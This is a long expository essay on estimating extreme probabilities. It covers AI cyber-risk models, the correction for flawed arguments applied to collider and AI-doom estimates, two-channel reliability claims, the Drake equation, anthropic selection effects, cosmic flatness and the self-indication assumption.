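In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French AI safety organisation, and elsewhere began to build models of this kind for specific dangers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the IDEA protocol to ask experts for a most probable value and a confidence interval for each input, then run a Monte Carlo simulation. They want regulators to be able to set limits on AI risk like those in aviation, where US rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

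*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to build nine models of cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The researchers first used data on past attacks to estimate these inputs for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and an expert checked each model. They then asked how the inputs would change for attackers using AI systems with given scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine experts gave estimates for one of the models, and language models simulating experts produced estimates at a larger scale.

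The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models gave similar probabilities, but they expected AI to increase the quantities by less and gave narrower ranges. If those ranges are too narrow, they do the same harm as an overconfident single number.

Murray and colleagues ran the simulation separately for each expert and then mixed the results, so one expert's near-zero input lowers that expert's total but not the other experts' totals. In seven of the nine models, the AI available during the research raised the estimated damage. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and published them mainly so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

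The code of practice for the EU's AI Act tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One leading option is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each event under every combination of its direct causes. It can include a shared cause, such as the stolen password. Simpler models often leave shared causes out by treating their inputs as independent.

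The drawback is that someone has to fill in all the tables, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from experts. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. An expert who fills them in quickly may enter zero for combinations that seem far-fetched, such as an attack that succeeds although all five defences are working. The network will then treat those combinations as impossible until someone changes the table.

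## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A model can include every cause of failure its makers know about and still be wrong because of a bad assumption or an arithmetic mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only the probability given that the report's argument is sound. To estimate the actual risk, readers also have to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

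Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound:

*P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)*

Suppose a report calculates that a catastrophe has a 1 in a billion chance of happening. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the reader's estimate of the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the cause would almost certainly be something the report got wrong.

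If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, P(*X* given *A*) would be zero, but the total would still be 1 in a million. This minimum resembles the floors that analysts use when pooling forecasts, but it comes from two judgements that a critic can dispute separately.

The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

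### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked at retraction rates for evidence of how large P(not-*A*) usually is. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were due to honest mistakes, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

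People also make mistakes in arithmetic when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors. Ord and colleagues conclude that it is not unreasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

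These rates are only a rough guide. Most rounding errors are harmless, and the relevant rate for a safety report is that of errors big enough to overturn its conclusion. Physicists may also make fewer mistakes than medical researchers. But in the example above, the chance of a flaw would have to be a thousand times lower, at one in a million, for the second term to be as small as the report's own figure.

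Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

*P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)*

To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, researchers take a theory of gravity, model the relevant bodies and their positions, and do the calculations. The theory only needs to be adequate. Newton's theory isn't exactly true, but it is accurate enough for many purposes.

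All three parts have failed in practice. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

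A second team that repeats the calculations can catch a mistake with units, but if it uses the same theory and model, it will reproduce any flaw in them. Even with the same model, different assumptions can change the answer enormously. Beard and colleagues compare two influenza estimates that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, so at least one must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

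### Collider safety

Safety assessments of particle colliders are the best-documented case. In 1999, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might create a dangerous "strangelet". This hypothetical particle would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. They argued that if such collisions could start a runaway reaction, the Moon would no longer exist and astronomers would see more exploding stars.

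Arnon Dar and colleagues used the number of exploding stars to calculate that the probability of a catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that with six billion people alive, this limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Kent stressed that the limit was not an estimate and that the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead with the experiment even if the risk is as high as the limit.

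Both groups also misinterpreted their own limits. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their upper limit on the risk rises to about 100% over that period. The other group, Wit Busza and colleagues, said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such comments after Kent objected.

Kent later guessed how Busza's group had gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should already have created about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. The Moon's existence is therefore overwhelming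 evidence against near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues were more concerned about errors in the derivation. Dar and colleagues reach their conclusion in about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the annual risk that Dar and colleagues calculated. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument, which did not account for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

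The next worry was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each meant to work even if the previous one failed:

- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they didn't evaporate, they could be harmless when cosmic rays made them but dangerous at the LHC only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and known physics suggests that they couldn't.
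- If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, without giving a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total risk, which comes almost entirely from the chance that the argument is wrong. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) adds that the astronomical observations could be mistaken, and that if one supporting paper turned out to be flawed, the argument would depend on just three stars.

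Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the case would have to be if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. The product of P(not-*A*) and P(*X* given not-*A*) would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the risk was that low without further argument, and recommended more work on the question.

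### The risk if the argument fails

P(*X* given not-*A*) is the weakest part of the method. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and the answer depends heavily on that value. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 and the report's figure at 1 in a billion.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Compared with the report |
|---|---|---|
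| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times higher |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | twice as high |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | the same |

People can easily invent numbers for such unknowns. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that the calculated chance of the first atomic bomb tests causing a global catastrophe, such as igniting the atmosphere, was slightly below three in a million, and that he would have cancelled the tests if it had been above three in a million. Kent found nothing in the technical analysis that could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

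A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the gap in the collider argument, they calculated a risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the limit they were correcting. Kent's own paper misstated one of Busza's limits by a factor of two for twelve years, but the error didn't affect its conclusions.

RHIC could destroy the Earth only if stable strange matter can exist, some of it carries a negative charge, and the collider can make it. A mistake in the cosmic-ray calculation wouldn't make any of these more likely. Someone who thinks there are good theoretical reasons to doubt all three could reasonably put P(*X* given not-*A*) far below 0.15%. But those reasons are also arguments, and they may contain the same mistake as the cosmic-ray argument.

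Another objection is that an argument's mistakes could just as easily make the true risk lower than the stated one. This is correct for a stated risk of 30%. But if the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, while it could be higher by millions of times that amount.

### Several arguments, and a correction for everything

As in a safety case, a second independent argument can greatly reduce the chance of being wrong. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if both are flawed is 1 in 1,000, adding the second argument lowers the formula's second term from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion.

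Arguments are rarely fully independent, though. Kent notes that the cosmic-ray limits for RHIC relied on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could have undermined both the theoretical case for safety and the limits meant to support it. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a shared mistake, the second term would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times higher than with independent arguments.

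Applying the same correction to every small risk would make them impossible to compare. Suppose a government estimates the risks from three hazards at 1 in 10 million, 1 in a billion and 1 in a trillion, then adds one in a million to each for possible mistakes. The results are 1.1, 1.001 and 1.000001 in a million. The original estimates differed by up to a factor of 100,000, but after the correction all three hazards look about equally dangerous, and their ranking depends on differences too small to trust.

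The correction could also seem to forbid every action, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works only when there is no reason to think that either acting or not acting is riskier. A new collider creates conditions that are rare on Earth, which is at least a reason to examine it more closely than a pencil. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection to precautions against AI and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

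Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about 1 in 10 million:

*0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷*

### Inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) made the same point for a wider audience. In its example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside the argument should be much lower, because political scientists misunderstand elections, programmers write bugs and staff mix up the candidates' names far more often than once in a billion times.

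Alexander's post also suggests that if the argument fails, you should believe whatever you would have believed without it. If the election model is worthless, the incumbent's chance goes back to about 50%. So if someone is only 99% confident in an argument, it can't lower their probability by more than a factor of about 100, however small a probability it gives. Commenters on the LessWrong forum had used cosmic rays to put the risk from the LHC at around 1 in 10²⁵. Someone who began at one in a million and was 99% confident in that argument should have ended at about 1 in 100 million.

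The post's most extreme example is a creationist calculation that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance are 10⁴'⁴⁷⁸'²⁹⁶ to 1. The calculation assumes that the parts came together at random in one step, which is not how biologists think life began. The arithmetic may well be right, but the odds don't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

Lotteries are an exception. If a billion people each hold one ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion even if someone has rigged the draw, because there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. A person would also estimate one in a billion without a detailed argument, so the chance that the argument is wrong doesn't change the estimate.

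A commenter on the post objected that doubts about physics could make a black-hole disaster less likely. The theory that predicts microscopic black holes at the LHC also predicts that they evaporate, and if the theory is wrong, they probably never form. This is a good reply to doubts about the whole theory but a weaker one to doubts about evaporation alone, because a theory could be right about how black holes form and wrong about whether they evaporate.

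A blogger writing as komponisto had already argued in *Advancing Certainty* that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect, and used the LHC as an example. In the discussion of Alexander's post, komponisto gave a personal example involving Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy. Komponisto had studied the evidence closely and put the probability of her guilt at 0.1%, then backed away from that estimate under social pressure, despite still considering it reasonable. Italy's highest court cleared Knox of the murder in 2015, but one verdict isn't enough evidence to tell whether 0.1% was a better estimate than 5%.

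Alexander doubted that anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. When komponisto argued that Kelvin's mistakes were a poor guide to modern physics because physicists had learned from them, Alexander replied that earlier scientists had also known about their predecessors' mistakes and had still made new ones.

A record of past mistakes is a reason to doubt an argument before examining it, and examining it can remove some of that doubt. But komponisto's reply works best in fields where people have had many chances to discover their mistakes. Physicists test their theories constantly, but nobody has tested an argument about superintelligence on a superintelligent system.

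### Arguments for near-certain doom

The correction works in the same way on very high probabilities, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose someone has an argument that gives AI catastrophe a probability of 99.999999%, the highest of Yampolskiy's published figures. They see a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and without it they would put the risk at 20%:

*0.99999999 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 96%*

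The risk is still very high, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe has risen from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 25. That could change what someone does, because work to prevent a disaster is easier to justify if it has a realistic chance of success.

Keeping the original figure would require far more trust in the argument. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50% when the argument fails, the chance of a flaw must be below 1 in 50 million. LeCun's "less than 0.01%" requires less trust, but only because it is a less extreme number. Someone who would put the risk at 5% without any argument for safety could get below 0.01% only if the chance of a flaw in their argument was under 1 in 500. That is still a lot of trust to place in an argument about technology that doesn't exist yet.

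*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three questions has an independent 10% chance of an answer that breaks the book's argument. The argument then has a 73% chance of being sound. If the risk of doom is 20% when the argument fails, the overall probability of doom once someone builds such an AI is at most about 78%.

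A flawed argument for doom can also have a true conclusion. Someone who would put the risk at 90% even without the book's argument gets an overall risk of 97%. As with the colliders, the result depends on the probability a person would assign if the argument failed, so anyone who gives a near-certain number should also state that probability.

### The probability of perfection

Software engineers have a similar problem with claims that a system will never fail. By the rule of three, a shutdown system would have to handle about three billion demands without a failure for testing alone to show that it fails less than once in a billion demands. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest instead estimating the probability that the system is perfect, meaning that it has no design fault that could ever cause a critical failure.

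Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be perfect.

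Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby show that:

*P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)*

The shutdown can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does. They can then multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect, because B's design fixes whether it is perfect. If both probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand provides no evidence about whether B is perfect.

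Engineers can't find how often two ordinary systems will both fail by multiplying their failure rates, because a demand hard enough to make one fail is more likely than an average demand to make the other fail too. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore usually fail together more than once in a million demands.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and the same discovery can change both. If A fails a test because the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes, which gives the same formula as for the six safeguards that share a password:

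*P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)*

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection. Multiplying the last two and adding *C* gives about 2 in 100,000. Making A ten times more reliable and cutting B's chance of imperfection to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

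Another version of the method does not combine the doubts into *C*. If assessors are 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million. Littlewood and Rushby call this "multiply the claims and add the doubts". This version doesn't give a single probability of failure, because it doesn't specify a failure rate for the remaining 15% of probability.

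For a single system, the formula becomes:

*P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)*

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the risk set to zero when the argument is sound. Someone who is 99% confident that a system is perfect, and expects an imperfect one to fail once in 1,000 demands, gets an overall risk of 1 in 100,000 per demand without having to claim 99.999% confidence in anything. Engineers can support both numbers with tests and experience of similar systems, but nobody has such evidence for arguments about extinction. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to "quasi-perfect" systems, which are so unlikely to fail that they are practically equivalent to perfect ones.

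The method suits systems simple enough for engineers to check completely. A single critical failure in final testing disproves the claim of perfection, and the engineers then have to replace the whole system. As with proofs in Lean, a formal proof can support the claim but can't establish it alone, because the specification may be wrong.

In 2005 an Airbus A340 on its way to London lost power in two engines although there was plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. The selected computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the system discarded its warnings unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace this to a common mistake in the requirements for judging a computer's health. Proving that each component met its requirements would not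 have revealed the mistake.

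## Near-certain premises in cosmology

Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, while engineers can test a shutdown system thousands of times. Even so, many people are almost certain that other civilisations exist, that no cosmic disaster will destroy the Earth soon, or that space is infinite. A few philosophers also take their own existence as enough evidence to be almost certain that the universe has a vast population.

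### Other civilisations

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so it seems some must have civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and the apparently lifeless sky.

Astronomers often use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The table lists these factors with the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018).

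| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 10% to 100% |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life starts | practically 0 to 100% |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.1% to 100% |
| Share of intelligent civilisations that become detectable | 1% to 100% |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

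Most people who use the equation enter a single number for each factor, as if they knew it exactly. Published results run from 0.0003 civilisations to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. If every factor were known exactly and the expected number were 100, the chance that the galaxy has no civilisations would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified example in which the probability of a civilisation at each of 100 billion stars is the product of nine factors. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally probable. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives a probability of one in a billion, so the expected number of civilisations is 100 and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. Drawing each factor at random from its range also gives an average of 100 civilisations, but the galaxy is empty about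 21% of the time. As in the simulation with four premises, a few high draws pull up the average. In half of all draws, the expected number is below nine.

Most of the uncertainty in the full model is about how often life starts. Nobody knows which chemical steps produced the first living things or how much of a planet's surface would have suited those steps. If a large molecule had to form by chance, a modest change in its size would change the waiting time enormously. Sandberg and colleagues therefore used a distribution with a median of one start per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

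The average result was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median was 0.32. The probability that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, the part from which light has had time to reach us. Sandberg and colleagues then accounted for the lack of any detected civilisations, which raised the probability to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures are based only on a search of 1,000 stars that found no signals. The high ones are based on the fact that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, which is strong evidence only if civilisations can travel between stars.

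These probabilities depend heavily on the range for the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues count us as alone in the observable universe if the equation gives fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ civilisations per galaxy. If life starts on at least 1 in 100,000 habitable planets, the equation gives at least that many even with every other factor at its minimum, so the 38% probability that we are alone would drop to zero.

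Life seems to have existed on Earth by about 4.2 billion years ago, not long after the planet formed, which is some evidence that life starts easily. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because evolution took about four billion years to produce humans and the Earth may stay habitable for only five or six billion. Any species that evolves as slowly as we did must come from a planet where life started early. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allowed for this and still found odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions. Someone who began at even odds would move to 93%, though Kipping adds that such conditions may be rare. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, conclude that the early start doesn't rule out life being very uncommon.

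Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that Sandberg and colleagues ignored one known civilisation, our own. If a model's expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is *n*, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. That probability is below 5% when *n* is below 0.051, so Baak and Snoek rejected all such models. In their reconstruction of the 2018 calculation, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 26% to 2.4%. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy fell less, from 48% to 32%.

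Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is controversial. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our existence is weak evidence of how common life is, because anyone who asks the question will find life on their own planet. Baak and Snoek's limit is also based only on the planets in the observable universe. If space extends far beyond it, humanity could easily have arisen somewhere even if life is too rare to appear twice in a region that size.

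The number of stars isn't enough to make anyone nearly certain that life exists elsewhere, and being nearly certain that we are alone requires an equally strong assumption about how rarely life starts.

### Disasters that would leave no witnesses

Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, which by the rule of three would put the risk of a disaster that sterilises the planet below one in a billion a year. This estimate is unreliable because no one could survive such a disaster to observe it, an effect called the anthropic shadow. Similarly, a researcher who phoned people the day after they played Russian roulette would hear about no deaths.

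Researchers call this kind of bias an observer selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival would look the same even if disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years and we had been lucky.

They avoid the bias by looking at objects whose destruction wouldn't have affected us. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than ten billion years old. If disasters of these kinds were frequent, some of these planets and stars would be missing.

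This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space that would destroy everything in its path. It would spread at the speed of light, so we could not see it coming or observe what it had done elsewhere. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. The formation dates that observers find should follow this rule:

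*share of observers whose planet formed at time t ∝ planets formed at time t × e⁻ᵗᐟᵀ*

Here *T* is the average time between disasters in a region. As a simplified example, suppose equal numbers of habitable planets formed 4.1 and 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If *T* is one billion years, only about 1 in 150 observers will live on a late planet, because late planets had to avoid disaster for five billion years longer. If there are no disasters, half of observers will. Finding ourselves on a late planet is then about 75 times as probable without disasters as with them.

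Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when habitable planets formed to conclude with 99.9% confidence that *T* is more than 1.1 billion years. The risk is therefore at most about 1 in a billion a year, or 1 in 10 million a century. They assumed that the rate of disasters is constant and that we are typical observers. They also relied on a model of planet formation whose uncertainties could change the result by about 20%.

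Adrian Kent, who had criticised the collider reports, objected to this use of the Earth's age in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. The calculation assumes that a disaster is as effective before a planet forms as after. That is wrong for an asteroid, which can't sterilise a planet that doesn't exist yet, and for a stray black hole, which would probably have moved on by the time the planet formed. For such disasters, the Earth's formation date provides no evidence about the risk. The objection is much weaker for vacuum decay, which would also prevent later planets from forming, and Tegmark and Bostrom's extended paper needs the formation date only for that case.

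The belief that nature won't suddenly destroy the Earth is therefore well supported, though not by the argument most people would give. The limit covers only disasters that permanently sterilise a planet and are unrelated to human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and other dangers that only new technology makes possible.

### An infinite universe

Cosmologists describe the shape of space with a curvature parameter. A value of zero means space is flat, so parallel lines stay the same distance apart. A negative value means space is closed, like a three-dimensional version of a sphere's surface, and a positive value means it is open, with parallel lines spreading apart. Popular accounts often say that closed space is finite and that flat or open space is infinite.

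Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call the second half of this a misconception. Curvature is a local property, and spaces with the same curvature can connect in different ways. In one kind of flat universe, a traveller who goes far enough in a straight line returns to the starting point, as if they had left a room through one wall and re-entered through the opposite one. That universe is flat everywhere and has no edge, but its volume is finite. There are 18 ways to connect flat space, and open spaces can also be finite.

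Astronomers have looked for such connections in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The connections could let light from one place reach us from two directions and produce matching patterns on the sky. No search has found definitive evidence of them, but the searches exclude only some of the possible shapes and sizes.

The curvature is very close to zero. The tightest result in *Planck 2018 results. X. Constraints on inflation* (2018) is 0.0007 ± 0.0037 at 95% confidence. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combines measurements of the background radiation with the DESI galaxy survey and gives 0.0027 ± 0.0012, about 2.5 standard deviations on the open side of flat. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 measurements. In *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), the gap is about 2.4 standard deviations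 but shrinks to less than two with a different analysis of the background radiation. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that data from the Planck satellite alone had instead pointed towards closed space.

None of these measurements could show that the curvature is exactly zero, because every measurement has a margin of error, and a margin that includes zero also includes infinitely many other values on both sides of it. As *Cosmology and Science Education* (2012) explains, observers can only narrow the limits. The theory of inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion just after the Big Bang, gives a reason to expect space to be nearly flat, but nearly flat space can still be closed and finite.

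Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2009), in *How flat can you get?*, calculate that no amount of data could settle the question if the curvature is within about 0.0001 of zero, because random lumps in the distribution of matter also create small curvatures. A closed universe with a curvature of −0.0001 would have a radius of curvature of about 1.4 trillion light-years. It would be finite, but nobody inside could tell it from a flat one by measuring its curvature.

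To calculate the probability that space is infinite, an analyst must first decide how probable exact flatness is. If the analyst treats every curvature in a continuous range as equally likely, a curvature of exactly zero has zero probability. Vardanyan and colleagues instead compared flat, closed and open space as three separate hypotheses, and assumed that space doesn't connect back on itself. Their probability of an infinite universe was between 67% and 98%, depending on the range of curvatures they allowed for closed and open space.

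The highest figure comes from odds of about 50 to 1 for flat over closed space and 200 to 1 for flat over open space. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable, these odds give flat or open space a combined probability of (1 + 1/200) ÷ (1 + 1/50 + 1/200), or 98%. But two of the three hypotheses make space infinite, so an infinite universe has a probability of 67% before any observations. The low end of the range is barely higher than that.

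Some observations could count against an infinite universe, but no comparable observation could prove that space goes on forever. *Multiverses and Cosmology* gives two examples of evidence against an infinite universe: a discovery that we can already see all the way around space, and a proof that the curvature of a uniform universe is on the closed side.

Some cosmologists go further and argue that nothing physical can be infinite. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* follows the mathematician David Hilbert in suggesting that infinity is a quantity nothing can reach, so it never occurs in physical reality. This would justify near-certainty that space is finite, but it rests on a view about the concept of infinity, not on observation. It is impossible to prove that space is infinite, but that doesn't show that it is finite.

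### The presumptuous philosopher

In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom imagined physicists who have narrowed the theories of the universe to two. On the first theory, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the second it contains a trillion times as many. The theories seem equally plausible, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the second theory is already about a trillion times more probable.

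The philosopher is using the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's own existence as evidence that there are many observers. In odds, it works like this:

*odds after = odds before × observers on theory 2 ÷ observers on theory 1*

Bostrom contrasted this with the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) describes the dispute between the two assumptions as central to the book. Self-sampling leaves the odds between Bostrom's theories at 1 to 1, because a random pick from either universe is certain to be an observer.

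Even if the physicists run the experiment, its result may not change the philosopher's mind. Suppose the result is a billion times more probable on the first theory than on the second. The philosopher's odds for the second theory then fall from a trillion to one down to a thousand to one, which is still a probability of 99.9%. If a theory with infinitely many observers has any positive starting probability, the same formula gives it a probability of exactly 100% against every theory with finitely many observers.

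The problem also arises outside imaginary theories. Brewer and colleagues consider a woman called Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She thinks the probability that life starts on a suitable planet is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from 1 down to some tiny number. If the lowest value is 10⁻³⁰, she begins with a 10% probability that life starts on more than 1 in 1,000 suitable planets. She then reasons that someone with exactly her memories is more likely to exist if life is common, which alone raises that 10% to 99.9%.

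Brewer and colleagues avoid this result by adding a second step. If the universe has *M* observers and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the chance that someone like her exists is about ε*M*. If such a person exists, the chance of picking her at random from all *M* observers is 1/*M*. Multiplying the two gives ε, whatever *M* is. Alice can then conclude only that life is common enough for observers to have had a reasonable chance of existing somewhere.

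Defenders of the self-indication assumption think the philosopher is right. *The Presumptuous Philosopher's Presumptuous Friend* describes two hotels, one with a million rooms and one with a single room, filled with copies of the same person. The philosopher wakes up in one room and says the odds are a million to one in favour of the big hotel. If both hotels exist, this is hard to deny, because nearly all the copies who reason this way will be right. Defenders apply the same reasoning when only one of the hotels exists and nobody knows which. Critics reply that in this case the other hotel has no guests to count.

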